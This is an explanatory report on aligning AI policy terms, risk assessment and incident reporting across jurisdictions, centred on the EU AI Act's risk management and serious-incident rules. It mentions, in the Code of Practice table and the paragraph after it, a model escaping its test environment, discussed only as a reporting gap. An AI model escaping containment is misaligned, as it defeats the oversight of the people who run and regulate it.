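# International cooperation on AI risk terms, risk assessment and incident reporting

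## What governments are trying to align, and why

Governments are trying to agree on what the main terms of AI policy mean, how to assess the risks of AI systems, and what companies and users should report about them. Since 2022 this work has produced mostly voluntary documents: glossaries, definitions, questionnaires, reporting forms, tables that match one country's guidance to another's, and joint tests. Authorities cannot enforce voluntary documents, but they can enforce the EU's AI Act of 2024, the first comprehensive set of binding rules on AI.

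Governments are cooperating because their national AI rules have diverged, partly unintentionally. *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), a study by the World Trade Organization's secretariat, cites a comparison of eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions, including Brazil, China, the EU and the United States. The comparison found that governments pursued different priorities, often set different requirements where they shared a priority, and used different scope and wording even where their requirements matched. A shared glossary will not remove political differences over priorities, but cooperation has the best chance of reducing differences in wording, which may be accidents of drafting.

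### Words, methods and reports

Governments can align their terms, so that "AI system" or "incident" means the same thing in each country's rules. They can align their methods for judging how dangerous a system is. They can also align their reporting, by agreeing on what developers and users disclose, to whom and when. Countries can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others. For example, two countries may define an incident identically while only one requires anyone to report it.

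In this invented example, a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. Its customers are employers in three countries, which have the following rules.

| | First country | Second country | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Recruitment software is "high-risk" by law | "Risk" means anything that could push an organisation off its objectives | The law covers "automated decisions", and a ranking counts as one |
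| Methods | The seller assesses risks to applicants and tests the software before sale | Seller and employer may follow a voluntary guide for managers | The employer assesses the effects on applicants |
| Reports | The seller tells an authority when the software has harmed someone | None, unless a customer asks | The employer publishes the assessment and reports near misses |

Although the software is identical everywhere, the company writes a technical file for the first country, answers customers' questionnaires in the second, and gives employers in the third material for their own assessments. All three cover, in some form, whether the software treats older applicants fairly. But if they use different age bands and thresholds for unfairness, the company has to rerun the test for each one.

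Now suppose an employer installs an update that would have ranked every applicant with a career break lower, but the company fixes the fault before anyone uses the update. Only the third country receives a report of the near miss. Someone comparing the three countries' figures would conclude that the third had the worst software.

EDB's *AI to boost global trade by 40 per cent*, an article from Singapore's Economic Development Board on the WTO's 2025 trade report, places Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States among the governments that rely on non-binding principles, often backed by technical standards. It places China, Brazil and the EU among those that write specific AI laws.

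### Harm, hazard and the two meanings of risk

Harm here means actual injury, loss or violation of rights suffered by people, property, communities or the environment. Engineers have traditionally used a narrower definition. Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, limits the word to "physical injury or damage to the health of people" and damage to property or the environment. That wording comes from the 1999 edition of Guide 51, which gives guidance to writers of safety standards. The 2014 edition dropped "physical", according to IADC Lexicon's *Harm*, an entry in a drilling industry glossary. Neither version obviously covers an applicant whom software rejects because of age, since that person is uninjured and has lost no property. The EU's AI Act does cover such cases, because it uses the methods of product safety law to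 protect fundamental rights as well.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. For the hiring software it might be training data from a firm that rarely hired anyone over fifty. (The OECD's term "AI hazard" means something else: an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, near misses included. The faulty update would be one.)

Three kinds of assessment recur in AI policy, and people mix them up:

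- A *risk assessment* identifies, analyses and evaluates what could go wrong with a system, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The guidance on AI risk management from ISO/IEC (2024) breaks it into the same steps.
- An *impact assessment* starts from the people a system touches and works out its effects on them, often on their rights.
- A *conformity assessment* checks a product against a fixed list of requirements. Under the AI Act, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains, this check leads to the CE marking, the seal that shows compliance with EU rules.

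All of this would be manageable if "risk" had one meaning. It has two, and both come from the same standards organisations.

ISO 31000, the general international guideline on risk management, is written for managers. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes its definition of risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk". The guideline defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The notes to that definition, which appear in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk*, add that an effect is a positive or negative deviation from what one expected, so an unexpected gain also counts as a risk.

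Product safety uses a different definition of risk. Electropedia's *risk* (2013) defines it as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm", which includes neither objectives nor possible benefits. This definition also goes back to Guide 51, whose current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), came from a joint group of ISO's consumer policy committee and the IEC's safety advisers. The AI Act uses "risk" in this sense. *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (Evas, 2024), a European Commission presentation, explicitly contrasts it with the sense managers use.

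A hypothetical example shows how far the two can diverge. An employer receives 10,000 applications for 100 posts. Of the applicants, 2,000 are well qualified, and 400 of those are over fifty. The software wrongly rejects 100 of the 400 because of their age.

The hiring software does the employer little harm. It still leaves 1,900 good candidates for 100 posts, and it saves €400,000 a year in recruiters' time. Managers estimate a 1 in 100 chance of a lawsuit costing €2 million, an expected loss of €20,000. In the ISO 31000 sense, with hiring and cost as the objectives, this is a small risk compared with the gain. But a qualified applicant over fifty has a one in four chance (100 in 400) of being unjustly rejected, and their livelihood is at stake. In the product-safety sense, the same software is a serious risk when harm includes violations of rights.

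An outage can also harm the employer more than the applicants. If the software goes down for a week at the height of the hiring season, the employer misses its targets, while the applicants wait a few days longer.

ISO 31000 allows an employer to count harm to rejected applicants by making fair treatment one of its objectives. But the organisation decides whether to do so, whereas under a law the legislature has already decided. The definition of risk also matters well beyond the risk assessment. Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out that a provider's risk management helps it settle what "effective" human oversight means for its product and which statistical properties of the data are "appropriate". A provider that starts from the wrong definition may get those wrong as well.

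### The bodies that do the work

The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies. It cannot fine anyone, but governments often copy its definitions, including the one for an AI system. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The group works through joint statements and voluntary codes.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It has a treaty on AI and a method called HUDERIA for assessing risks to human rights. The Council of Europe's *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary* (2025) stresses that states outside the organisation may also sign the treaty. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

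ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) write technical standards through national member bodies, and they work on AI jointly, hence "ISO/IEC". Their European counterparts are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. In 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which drafts harmonised standards for the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, once the EU has cited one of these standards in its official journal, the law presumes that a product built to it complies, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise.

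The closest thing to a common dictionary is ISO/IEC 22989, published in July 2022. It covers terms for AI in general, data, machine learning, neural networks, trustworthiness, language processing and computer vision, and describes the life cycle of an AI system and the roles of those involved. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), it is meant to support the drafting of other standards and communication between interested parties. JTC 21 adopted the text unchanged in June 2023. This required the national standards bodies of 34 countries, from Iceland to Türkiye, to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones by the end of the year.

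A single vocabulary now has formal standing across Europe, but it does not settle what the law means. BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), the identical British edition, warns that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". The standard's roles also do not exactly match those in the AI Act. ISO/IEC 22989 has separate entries for an "AI producer" and an "AI provider", while the Act's "provider" is whoever develops a system and places it on the market. A company that uses the standard's vocabulary to work out its legal duties could therefore pick the wrong role.

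### Why trade rules favour international standards

Governments have a legal reason to start from international standards. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers product rules, standards and certification procedures, which must not discriminate against foreign products or restrict trade more than their purpose requires. Members must also use relevant international standards as a basis for their own rules, and a regulation that follows such a standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Governments may depart from a standard for legitimate reasons, and developing countries have extra latitude, but a regulation that departs from the standard loses that presumption.

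Members also have to show each other certain draft regulations while there is still time to change them. The EU notified its proposal for the AI Act in 2021, and other members later raised it as a "specific trade concern", a WTO procedure for objecting without starting a formal dispute. Where rules still differ, the agreement encourages governments to accept one another's test results. WTO economists and lawyers cite an estimate, not specific to AI, that such mutual recognition agreements tend to raise the value of exports by 15 to 40 per cent.

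This applies less clearly to the hiring software. The TBT Agreement, part of WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, applies to "all products", which means goods. A medical scanner containing AI is plainly a good, but software that an employer rents online looks more like a service, and services fall under a different agreement with weaker transparency duties. WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) notes that governments notify comparatively few measures on services, that members have long disagreed about whether some digital products are goods or services, and that no WTO dispute had yet dealt directly with AI-specific rules. For much AI software, the pressure from trade law is therefore indirect, and comes from the fact that a government that has adopted an international standard for machines has little reason to create a second set of terms for software.

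### The case for alignment and the case against

The main argument for alignment is cost. Humera Malik, who runs the Canadian industrial AI firm Canvass AI, told a WTO workshop that divergent rules strain a small company's resources and make new markets hard to enter without specialist knowledge. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's joint glossary, *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, promises greater legal certainty, earlier detection of new risks and lower compliance costs. Duplicate testing seems very likely to waste money. It is much less clear how much of that waste comes from differences in terminology, which are all a glossary can help with, and how much comes from laws that require different things.

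Comparable evidence may be the better argument for shared definitions. If three countries define unfair rejection by AI hiring systems in the same way, a regulator in one can use test results from another, and regulators can recognize three reports of the same fault as a pattern instead of unrelated complaints. Regulators in a country with no reports of the fault can then check for it before any applicant there is unfairly rejected.

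But the only text everyone will sign may be a weak one. WTO staff say scholars disagree about this. Some think it difficult, or even inappropriate, to seek a common denominator on ethical and moral values, which societies weigh differently. Others reply that "foundational" standards, those on terminology and concepts, are less contentious, and that standards on values could stick to general principles that most states already accept. This reply is only partly convincing, because "risk" is among the most foundational terms, and the choice between its two meanings determines whether the effect on a rejected applicant counts.

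The Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* also objects that some existing AI standards defer to "applicable legal requirements" where they could have invoked international human rights norms. A company can then apply the same standard everywhere and still give people weak protection in countries with weak laws. ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, responded to concerns of this kind in December 2025 with the Seoul Statement. According to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025), they committed to considering social questions when drafting standards and to deepening their understanding of how standards and human rights interact. These commitments concern process and do not change the wording of existing standards.

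The other objection is that alignment takes choices away from governments. Formally, governments keep those choices. Locks (2023), a WTO official, describes the TBT Agreement as a balance between freer trade and each member's right to protect its public at the level it considers appropriate. In practice, however, a common standard reflects the preferences of those who helped write it. More than 70 per cent of WTO members are low- or middle-income economies, but by the WTO's count only 38 per cent of participants in ISO/IEC's AI work come from developing economies. Shortages of money, expertise and language skills keep others from taking part.

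The EU has shown that a large market can decline to adopt international standards, even though it says it prefers them. When Commission staff compared ISO/IEC's two main AI management standards, 23894 on risk and 42001 on management systems, with the AI Act, Evas and a colleague reported mismatches that began with the definition of risk. The Commission asked for European standards instead. A draft on risk management, described in ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), keeps a European definition of risk that covers health and safety and fundamental rights. The Act also requires a quality management system, and the Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with that requirement. A seller of hiring software who follows ISO/IEC 42001 therefore cannot assume that it meets this part of the Act.

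## The EU AI Act as the binding yardstick

Definitions in the EU's AI Act have legal consequences. If a system counts as "high-risk", the company that sells it must assess its risks, test it and report serious incidents, and authorities can fine a company that does not. The Act covers any provider that places AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, whatever country the provider comes from (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the text). For example, it covers a Canadian company that sells AI hiring software to a single employer in Lyon.

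Only part of the Act applies as of December 2026. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had duties since August 2025. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, days before most of them would have taken effect. Those duties now start in December 2027 for hiring software and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

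### From a definition of risk to a list of systems

Article 3(2) uses "risk" in the product-safety sense, the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The Act does not leave each company to apply this formula and decide whether its own product deserves regulation. Legislators made that judgement in advance for whole classes of systems, and wrote the result into Article 6 and two annexes. (The definition of an "AI system", which determines what the Act covers at all, comes largely from the OECD.)

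Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an independent body to check the product before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the legislation, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

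Annex III lists high-risk uses rather than products, covering biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Software that sorts CVs falls under employment. Under Article 6(3), a system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs into a common format. This exception never covers systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by suitability will usually count as profiling. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

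*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefines "safety component" because the original definition "does not provide the necessary clarity". A component now qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not qualify. A program that shortens waiting times for a lift would therefore fall outside the definition, unless its failure could endanger passengers. The provider has to do a small risk assessment of such a failure to determine whether the program qualifies.

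### Risk management under Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life. For the hiring software, with invented figures, the process might go like this:

1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when employers use the software as intended. One of them is that it rejects qualified applicants because of their age.
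2. The provider estimates and evaluates these risks, including under misuse that it could reasonably foresee. It finds that the software wrongly rejects 25 per cent of qualified applicants over fifty and 2 per cent of younger ones. A foreseeable misuse is that employers never look at the rejected applications.
3. The provider adds risks that emerge after sale, using data it collects from customers.
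4. The provider chooses countermeasures, starting with the design. It retrains the model. For what remains, it adds a control, such as a recruiter's review of a sample of rejections. It also gives employers instructions and, where appropriate, training.
5. The provider tests the software before sale, against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand. Its threshold is a gap of at most two percentage points between the age groups. After retraining, the rates are 3 and 2 per cent, and the software passes.
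6. The provider judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and overall.

Providers also have to consider whether the system is likely to affect children or other vulnerable groups. They only have to deal with risks that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or information. If an employer advertises its jobs only where young people will see them, that is outside the seller's Article 9 process. (Some deployers have to assess effects on fundamental rights themselves, under Article 27.)

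The weak point is that Article 9 gives no figure for what counts as "acceptable". In the example, the provider picked the measure, set the threshold and judged the result, and a competitor could have allowed a gap of five points. An authority may disagree afterwards, but neither side can cite an agreed number. Harmonised standards could supply more of that detail.

### The missing standards

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The first harmonised standard, on quality management systems for AI providers, came out in October 2026. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is still working on the rest. Following a published standard gives a company no legal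 advantage until the EU has cited it.

ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 were already finished, so adopting them would have been much quicker. But Commission staff had objected to their definition of risk, and the difference matters for Article 9. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor checks whether an organisation follows its own management system. The standard requires an assessment of effects on people but largely leaves the organisation to decide what to do about them. In principle, a seller could pass the audit with software that wrongly rejects one in four older applicants, as long as the seller had recorded the problem and had a process for handling it. Article 9 requires the seller to reduce that risk as far as is technically feasible and to test the product. ISO/IEC 23894 consists only of recommendations, so it has no requirements that a product could fail.

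Under the omnibus, the Commission must now also ask the standards bodies for standards that let a company satisfy the AI Act and the older product laws together, so that a maker of medical scanners, for example, does not have to test and document the same thing twice. If standards do not arrive, the Commission can write "common specifications", and companies that follow them are also presumed to comply.

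### Who reports a serious incident, and when

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

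The wording closely resembles the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident. Harm must already have happened, so a company that fixes a faulty update before anyone uses it does not have to report it under Article 73.

On 26 September 2025, the Commission published for comment draft guidance on how it would apply these rules, with a reporting template (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, reporting often begins with the deployer. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider "immediately", which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

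The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. If the provider does not know where that was, it reports in the country where the deployer has its place of business. It must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. This limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

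Suppose a Dutch company brings new hiring software to market in January 2028, after the high-risk rules have started. On 7 February an employer in Madrid discovers that the software has been rejecting women, and it tells the company the next day. The company must report to the Spanish authority by 23 February at the latest. If the software is also rejecting women in France and Poland at the same time, the incident is probably also a widespread infringement, and the deadline is 10 February.

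The omnibus changed who receives the report for some companies. If one company or corporate group developed both the software and the general-purpose model underneath, the report usually goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees such models. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reprints the amendments, includes this rule. The AI Office then passes the information to the authority in the provider's home country. A company that builds its hiring software on someone else's model still reports to a national authority.

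After reporting, the provider has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause, so overwriting logs or training data without telling them would be a breach. The European Commission expects providers to answer authorities within 24 hours. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It also informs the Commission and, if fundamental rights are at stake, the bodies that protect them.

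Reporting duties under other laws considerably narrow what must be reported under the AI Act. Operators of power and water networks already report serious disruptions under EU directives on critical entities and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity directive requires a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. For AI used in such infrastructure, the Commission concludes in its draft that the AI Act requires reports only of fundamental rights violations. An ordinary blackout would be reported under the infrastructure laws, while an AI system that systematically cuts power to low-income areas would be reported under the AI Act. The AI Act's two-day deadline for infrastructure incidents would therefore rarely apply. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the draft, which counts irreversible disruptions reported under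 the cybersecurity directive as serious incidents under the AI Act too.

Providers of AI for medical devices and much of finance likewise have to report only rights violations under Article 73. The article does not cover cars or aircraft. Since the omnibus, it no longer covers machinery either, although the Commission has to add corresponding duties to machinery law by August 2028.

### How the Commission reads the vague terms

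Article 3(49) uses the word "serious" three times without setting a threshold for it, and "incident" has no definition. Companies had told the EU in consultations that they needed more clarity about how to comply, and the EU gave this as one reason for the omnibus. The Commission tried to answer such questions about incident reports in its draft guidance, but its answers vary in quality.

The European Commission is clearest on causation and on health. It treats a malfunction as the cause of harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This includes indirect effects, such as a doctor making a wrong diagnosis by relying on AI that misread a scan. User errors that nobody could have expected do not count. The Commission's list of what counts as "serious harm to health", adapted from guidance on medical devices, covers a life-threatening illness, impairment of a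 body function, a stay in hospital, or a psychological illness that keeps someone from significant life activities. A company could apply this list without much legal advice.

Its reading of property damage is harder to use. Damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose. The cost of repair is "not decisive", yet the damage should in any case exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. For infrastructure, one example of a serious disruption is "disruption in social and economic activities", which describes almost any power cut. The main limit on what counts is the requirement that the disruption be irreversible. The examples of irreversible disruption are concrete, such as a destroyed substation that takes years to replace, or patient records that nobody can restore.

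The Commission adds a condition on fundamental rights that the Act does not contain. The legislators left the word "serious" out of this provision, so read literally, the Act makes any breach of an obligation that protects fundamental rights reportable. The Commission thinks authorities would then receive too many reports that need no action. It would require reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Charter is the EU's bill of rights.

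That filter is sensible, but it leaves unclear whether the hiring software that rejected 100 of 400 qualified applicants over fifty would have to be reported. One of the Commission's examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, which suggests it would, but a hundred people at one employer may not count as "a large scale". Guidance also cannot amend the Act, so a court could still apply the wording as enacted.

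The draft has gaps. Its sentence on when a provider should contact the independent body that certified its product breaks off after "if". The draft also predates the omnibus, so it does not mention that some providers now report to the AI Office. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In late July the Commission had still not published one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

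### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act puts the most capable general-purpose models in a separate class and presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect them against theft and attack. Article 55(1)(c) also requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. They must report "without undue delay", and the article sets no other time limit.

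There is also a mismatch of terms, because the Act defines a serious incident only for AI *systems*, and Article 55 concerns *models*. The European Commission relies on other documents to bridge the gap, chiefly the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Providers choose whether to sign the Code. Its ninth safety commitment sets deadlines for a first report, which run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved:

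| What happened | High-risk system (Article 73) | Model with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its own escape | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

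The main difference is the row on cybersecurity. If someone copies the parameters of a leading model, signatories have five days to report it, even if the copying causes none of the harms in Article 3(49) for months. Signatories send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events, the harm and the people affected, the model's role, the company's response and the root cause. Signatories also submit a report on each model to the AI Office before release.

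Companies that sign the Code have a recognised way to show that they comply. But the European Parliament notes that the Code does not give them the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would, and that as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. Companies that do not sign must report incidents "without undue delay" rather than by fixed deadlines, and must show in some other way that they meet Article 55. The Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models dates from 4 November 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, while the template for high-risk systems is still a draft.

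The rules are less certain to cover the incidents that worry people most. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The definition in Article 3(49) gives some support to this concern. If a model escapes a test environment and someone stops it before it damages anything, none of the listed harms has occurred. Reporting would then depend on whether the event counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code and whether the company had signed the Code. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

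### What applies in December 2026

The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties would have started. The European Union blamed late standards and slow governments, many of which had not set up the authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. These are the resulting dates, from the amended text and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

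| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definitions, AI literacy, the original eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market by then, 2 August 2027 |
| Transparency rules, for example on labelling AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material; marking of output by generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
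| High-risk systems in Annex III, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk systems in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

It is unclear when Article 73 starts to apply. It belongs to a chapter that the omnibus did not postpone, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an online edition of the text, gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. On that basis, providers of high-risk systems would already have to report serious incidents. But Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, does not apply to hiring software until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission's list of what authorities began to enforce in August 2026 includes general-purpose models, prohibitions,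 transparency and AI literacy, but not incident reports. Most plausibly, Article 73 is formally in force but in practice binds nobody before December 2027.

The exemption in Article 111 could matter more than the delay because it covers a type of system, not just the copies already sold. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can still sell the same version in 2030 without carrying out an Article 9 assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Most software changes often, so many sellers will lose the exemption quickly. Until then, they have a reason to put off any major redesign, including one that would rank applicants more fairly.

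Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the omnibus more cosmetic than real and said that Brussels had mainly given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments left these demands largely unchanged. The Future of Privacy Forum agrees that the core obligations did not change. This makes it easier to compare the Act with voluntary frameworks, since Article 9 and the definition of a serious incident remain as legislators wrote them in 2024.

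### Powers and fines

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but under the amended *Article 113* the Commission could not fine their providers until 2 August 2026. Since then it has also been able to demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

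The omnibus extended the Commission's reach from models to many of the systems built on them. The AI Office now has sole authority over providers who build a system on their own general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for exceptions that include regulated products, critical infrastructure and some systems for law enforcement and finance. Within its area, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, examine records, question staff and order a company to explain how its system works. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate, according to the Future of Life Institute's reprint. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion would pay up to about €1.4 million a day.

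The maximum fine for offences involving AI systems is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving authorities false information. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. The omnibus extended the lower limit to somewhat larger firms, except for prohibited practices.

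This scale does not clearly cover a missed incident report. Article 99, which sets the fines, lists the duties that carry the 3 per cent ceiling, but the list does not include Article 73, which requires incident reports. The omnibus closed this gap for companies under the AI Office by making any breach of the Act punishable at that level. For everyone else, including a small seller of hiring software built on another company's model, the penalty for failing to report depends largely on national law.

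It also requires an authority to impose it. Member states were supposed to designate theirs by 2 August 2025. Almost a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only a few had notified the Commission of the contact point for other authorities to use. It named Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, and said Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had yet to complete their national decisions.

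## The EU-US roadmap and glossary

The EU and the United States began trying to bring their AI terms and methods closer together while the AI Act was still a draft. They worked through the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum for talks that they had set up in June 2021. It produced a non-binding roadmap in December 2022 and a non-binding glossary, with editions in May 2023 and April 2024.

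The TTC consisted of periodic meetings between ministers, with working groups of officials and experts in between. It could not make rules, and both sides insisted on keeping control of their own. Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, attributes this loose design partly to lessons from the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, a much more ambitious agreement that the two sides never concluded. Non-binding talks went faster, but the ministers' agreements had limited effect.

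AI was one of the easier subjects at the December 2022 meeting. The main dispute was over US subsidies for American-made electric cars. Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, stayed away because the agenda left too little time for the subsidies. Critics gave the meeting an "F", but Jeanmaire thinks that leaving the disputes aside made room for progress on AI.

### What the roadmap promised

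The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) acknowledges that the two sides might disagree about who should assess an AI system's risks, whether the law should require a risk management system, and how far to rely on voluntary measures. It leaves these questions open and deals with terms, standards and tests. Article 9 of the AI Act now settles the questions for high-risk systems sold in the EU.

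The EU and the US wanted "interoperable definitions" of words such as "risk", "harm" and "bias". They would support work on international standards, starting with trustworthiness, bias and risk management. They would also build a shared online repository, open to anyone, of metrics and methods for measuring how trustworthy an AI system is. Regulators on either side would not have to use its contents.

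The roadmap also promised interoperable tests and a tracker of existing and emerging risks, based partly on data about incidents and harms. The tests were to measure more than accuracy, because accuracy alone does not show whether a system is fit for use. For instance, if the hiring software in the earlier example makes no mistakes except wrongly rejecting 100 qualified applicants over fifty, it is right about 99 per cent of the 10,000 applications but still turns away a quarter of the qualified older applicants.

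Most of these promises are weak. The two sides "intend" to build the repository and "expect" to support studies of existing tools. The short-term objectives are mostly procedural steps, such as setting up three expert groups, writing work plans and agreeing on criteria for choosing tools. The long-term objectives have no dates.

### What the two sides delivered

The glossary is the one promise that the two sides clearly kept, though only in part. The roadmap named nine terms as examples of what it would cover, and four of them still had no shared definition in April 2024:

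| Term named in the roadmap | First edition, May 2023 | Second edition, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy, bias | Defined | Amended |
| Robustness, safety, security | Defined | Unchanged |
| Risk, harm | Set aside as "pending" | Still not defined |
| Risk threshold, interpretability | No entry | No entry |

Officials told stakeholders early on that the TTC "will not produce standards", according to the European Commission's *TTC Working Group 1*, a one-page record of the event. Its role was to exchange information and encourage experts to take part in international bodies. Risk management was one of the three areas where the two sides had hoped to start, yet the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for European standards on it in the same month that the first edition of the glossary came out. The roadmap did not prevent the EU from pursuing its own risk management standard, the one that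 mattered most for Article 9.

At the same event, officials put off the shared repository to "the longer term". The roadmap had only announced an intention to create it, although Jeanmaire wrote in January 2023 that the roadmap "launched" it. No joint repository seems to have followed. NIST has since built its own catalogue, the *Metrology Center*, which lists metrics and test methods and links each to a characteristic in NIST's voluntary risk framework. Anyone can propose an entry, and the review is public.

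Some of the catalogue's entries would suit the hiring software well. "Conditional statistical parity", for example, requires software to accept people with the same relevant features at the same rate, whatever group they belong to. Software that accepts 98 per cent of qualified younger applicants and 75 per cent of qualified applicants over fifty would fail this test. The catalogue is close to what the roadmap described, except that it is organised around an American framework and NIST runs it. NIST stresses that listing a metric is not an endorsement.

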